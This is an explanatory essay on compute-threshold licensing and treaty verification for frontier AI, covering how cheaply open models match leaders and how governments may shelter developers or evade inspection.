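Open models show how quickly a compute threshold for licences can go out of date. The figures in this table are estimates by Epoch AI, which marks the one for GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | Yes |
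| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outscored it with less than a sixth of the compute. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The 2.8 figure understates the trend because DeepSeek-V3 surpassed GPT-4's performance rather than just matching it.

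The later pairs suggest a much faster fall in the compute needed. Kimi K2.5 came within the margin of error of GPT-5's score in under six months, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. But this comparison is better evidence of how little compute a company needs to follow a leader than of general progress. A follower can learn from the leader's published methods, and sometimes from its model's answers. These figures also leave out the compute used in failed experiments.

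All six models would have exceeded Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP, but none would have needed a licence under Belfield's threshold of 10^26. Under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, the three closed models would be presumed to pose systemic risk, but the three open ones would not. A regime meant to cover open models would need a limit much closer to 10^24, which would also burden small developers.

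Training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 1,700 H100s running for 100 days, at the speed assumed earlier, and renting them would have cost about $12 million. Intelligence services might miss a cluster that small. Running a model can take far less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less, and inspectors can't visit every home with a gaming computer.

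### Firms that a government shelters or directs

The companies behind the leading open models have offices, staff and bank accounts, so their home government could easily regulate them. If it doesn't want to, other governments would struggle to enforce obligations against these companies.

Israel partly protected NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, from an American lawsuit. WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019 for hacking about 1,400 users. In July 2020 Israeli officials seized files from NSO's offices to keep them out of the case, according to documents that *The Guardian* and other outlets reported on in 2024. WhatsApp still won a jury award of about $168 million in 2025. The judge later cut this to about $4 million, but she also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The outcome might have been different if NSO had been more important to Israel, or if Israel had been less friendly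 with the United States.

Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs shows how quickly such cooperation can end. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil gang at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and by April Russian officials were complaining that the United States had closed the channel the two governments used for such cases. There was no longer anyone to receive the evidence against other gangs, though that evidence hadn't changed.

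The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could fail for the same reason. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That may help, since the two militaries will want to keep talking when relations are bad. But the agreements remain vague. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how their November understanding will work.

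If a government directs a firm, the firm's conduct may legally count as the state's. Resolution 1540 doesn't treat such a firm as a non-state actor, because it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If an AI rule used the same definition, a government could exempt a favoured developer by authorising its work. The treaty would therefore need to ban the forbidden training for states as well as private firms, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemical weapons.

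Inspectors would also have to assume that the government was helping to deceive them. Scher and Thiergart make this assumption and conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. They find it promising to limit the data links between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips can run models for users but can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code. But they would need to know that the data centre exists, and most of the methods in their report still need years of development.

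### Manageable or bound to leak?

Some researchers think private actors are the manageable part of the problem. Belfield argues that frontier training depends on huge, visible sites and on a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies, whereas each good that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. He expects that regulators will need to watch only five to ten large companies. In 2024 he thought a frontier run in 2030 might use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

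Others expect some actors to evade any regime. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms and training spread over many sites among the core difficulties of verification. They also point out that the visibility of today's data centres is a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty. Companies build openly because large training runs are legal, and anyone who continued them after a ban would hide.

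These views mostly concern different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. The cost of being first to develop a new AI capability has been rising, while the cost of matching an existing one has been falling. Governments can probably monitor the few companies at the frontier, but they probably can't stop many others from reaching the same level a year or two later unless they keep lowering the regulatory threshold and also control model releases.

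Whether that delay is enough depends on the danger. With cyberattacks, defenders who have a better model can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. A better model does much less to protect people from a biological weapon, so a leaked model would remain dangerous however much better the newest models became.

The view that the problem is manageable would gain support if open models fell more than a year behind as frontier training runs became more expensive, or if inspectors in a trial reliably found hidden clusters of 1,000 to 2,000 chips. The opposing view would gain support if a developer that no government had been watching released a near-frontier model, or if someone completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP across many small sites. So far the leading open models have come from well-known companies, which favours Belfield's view, but they have needed only a fraction of the compute he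 expected regulators to look for.
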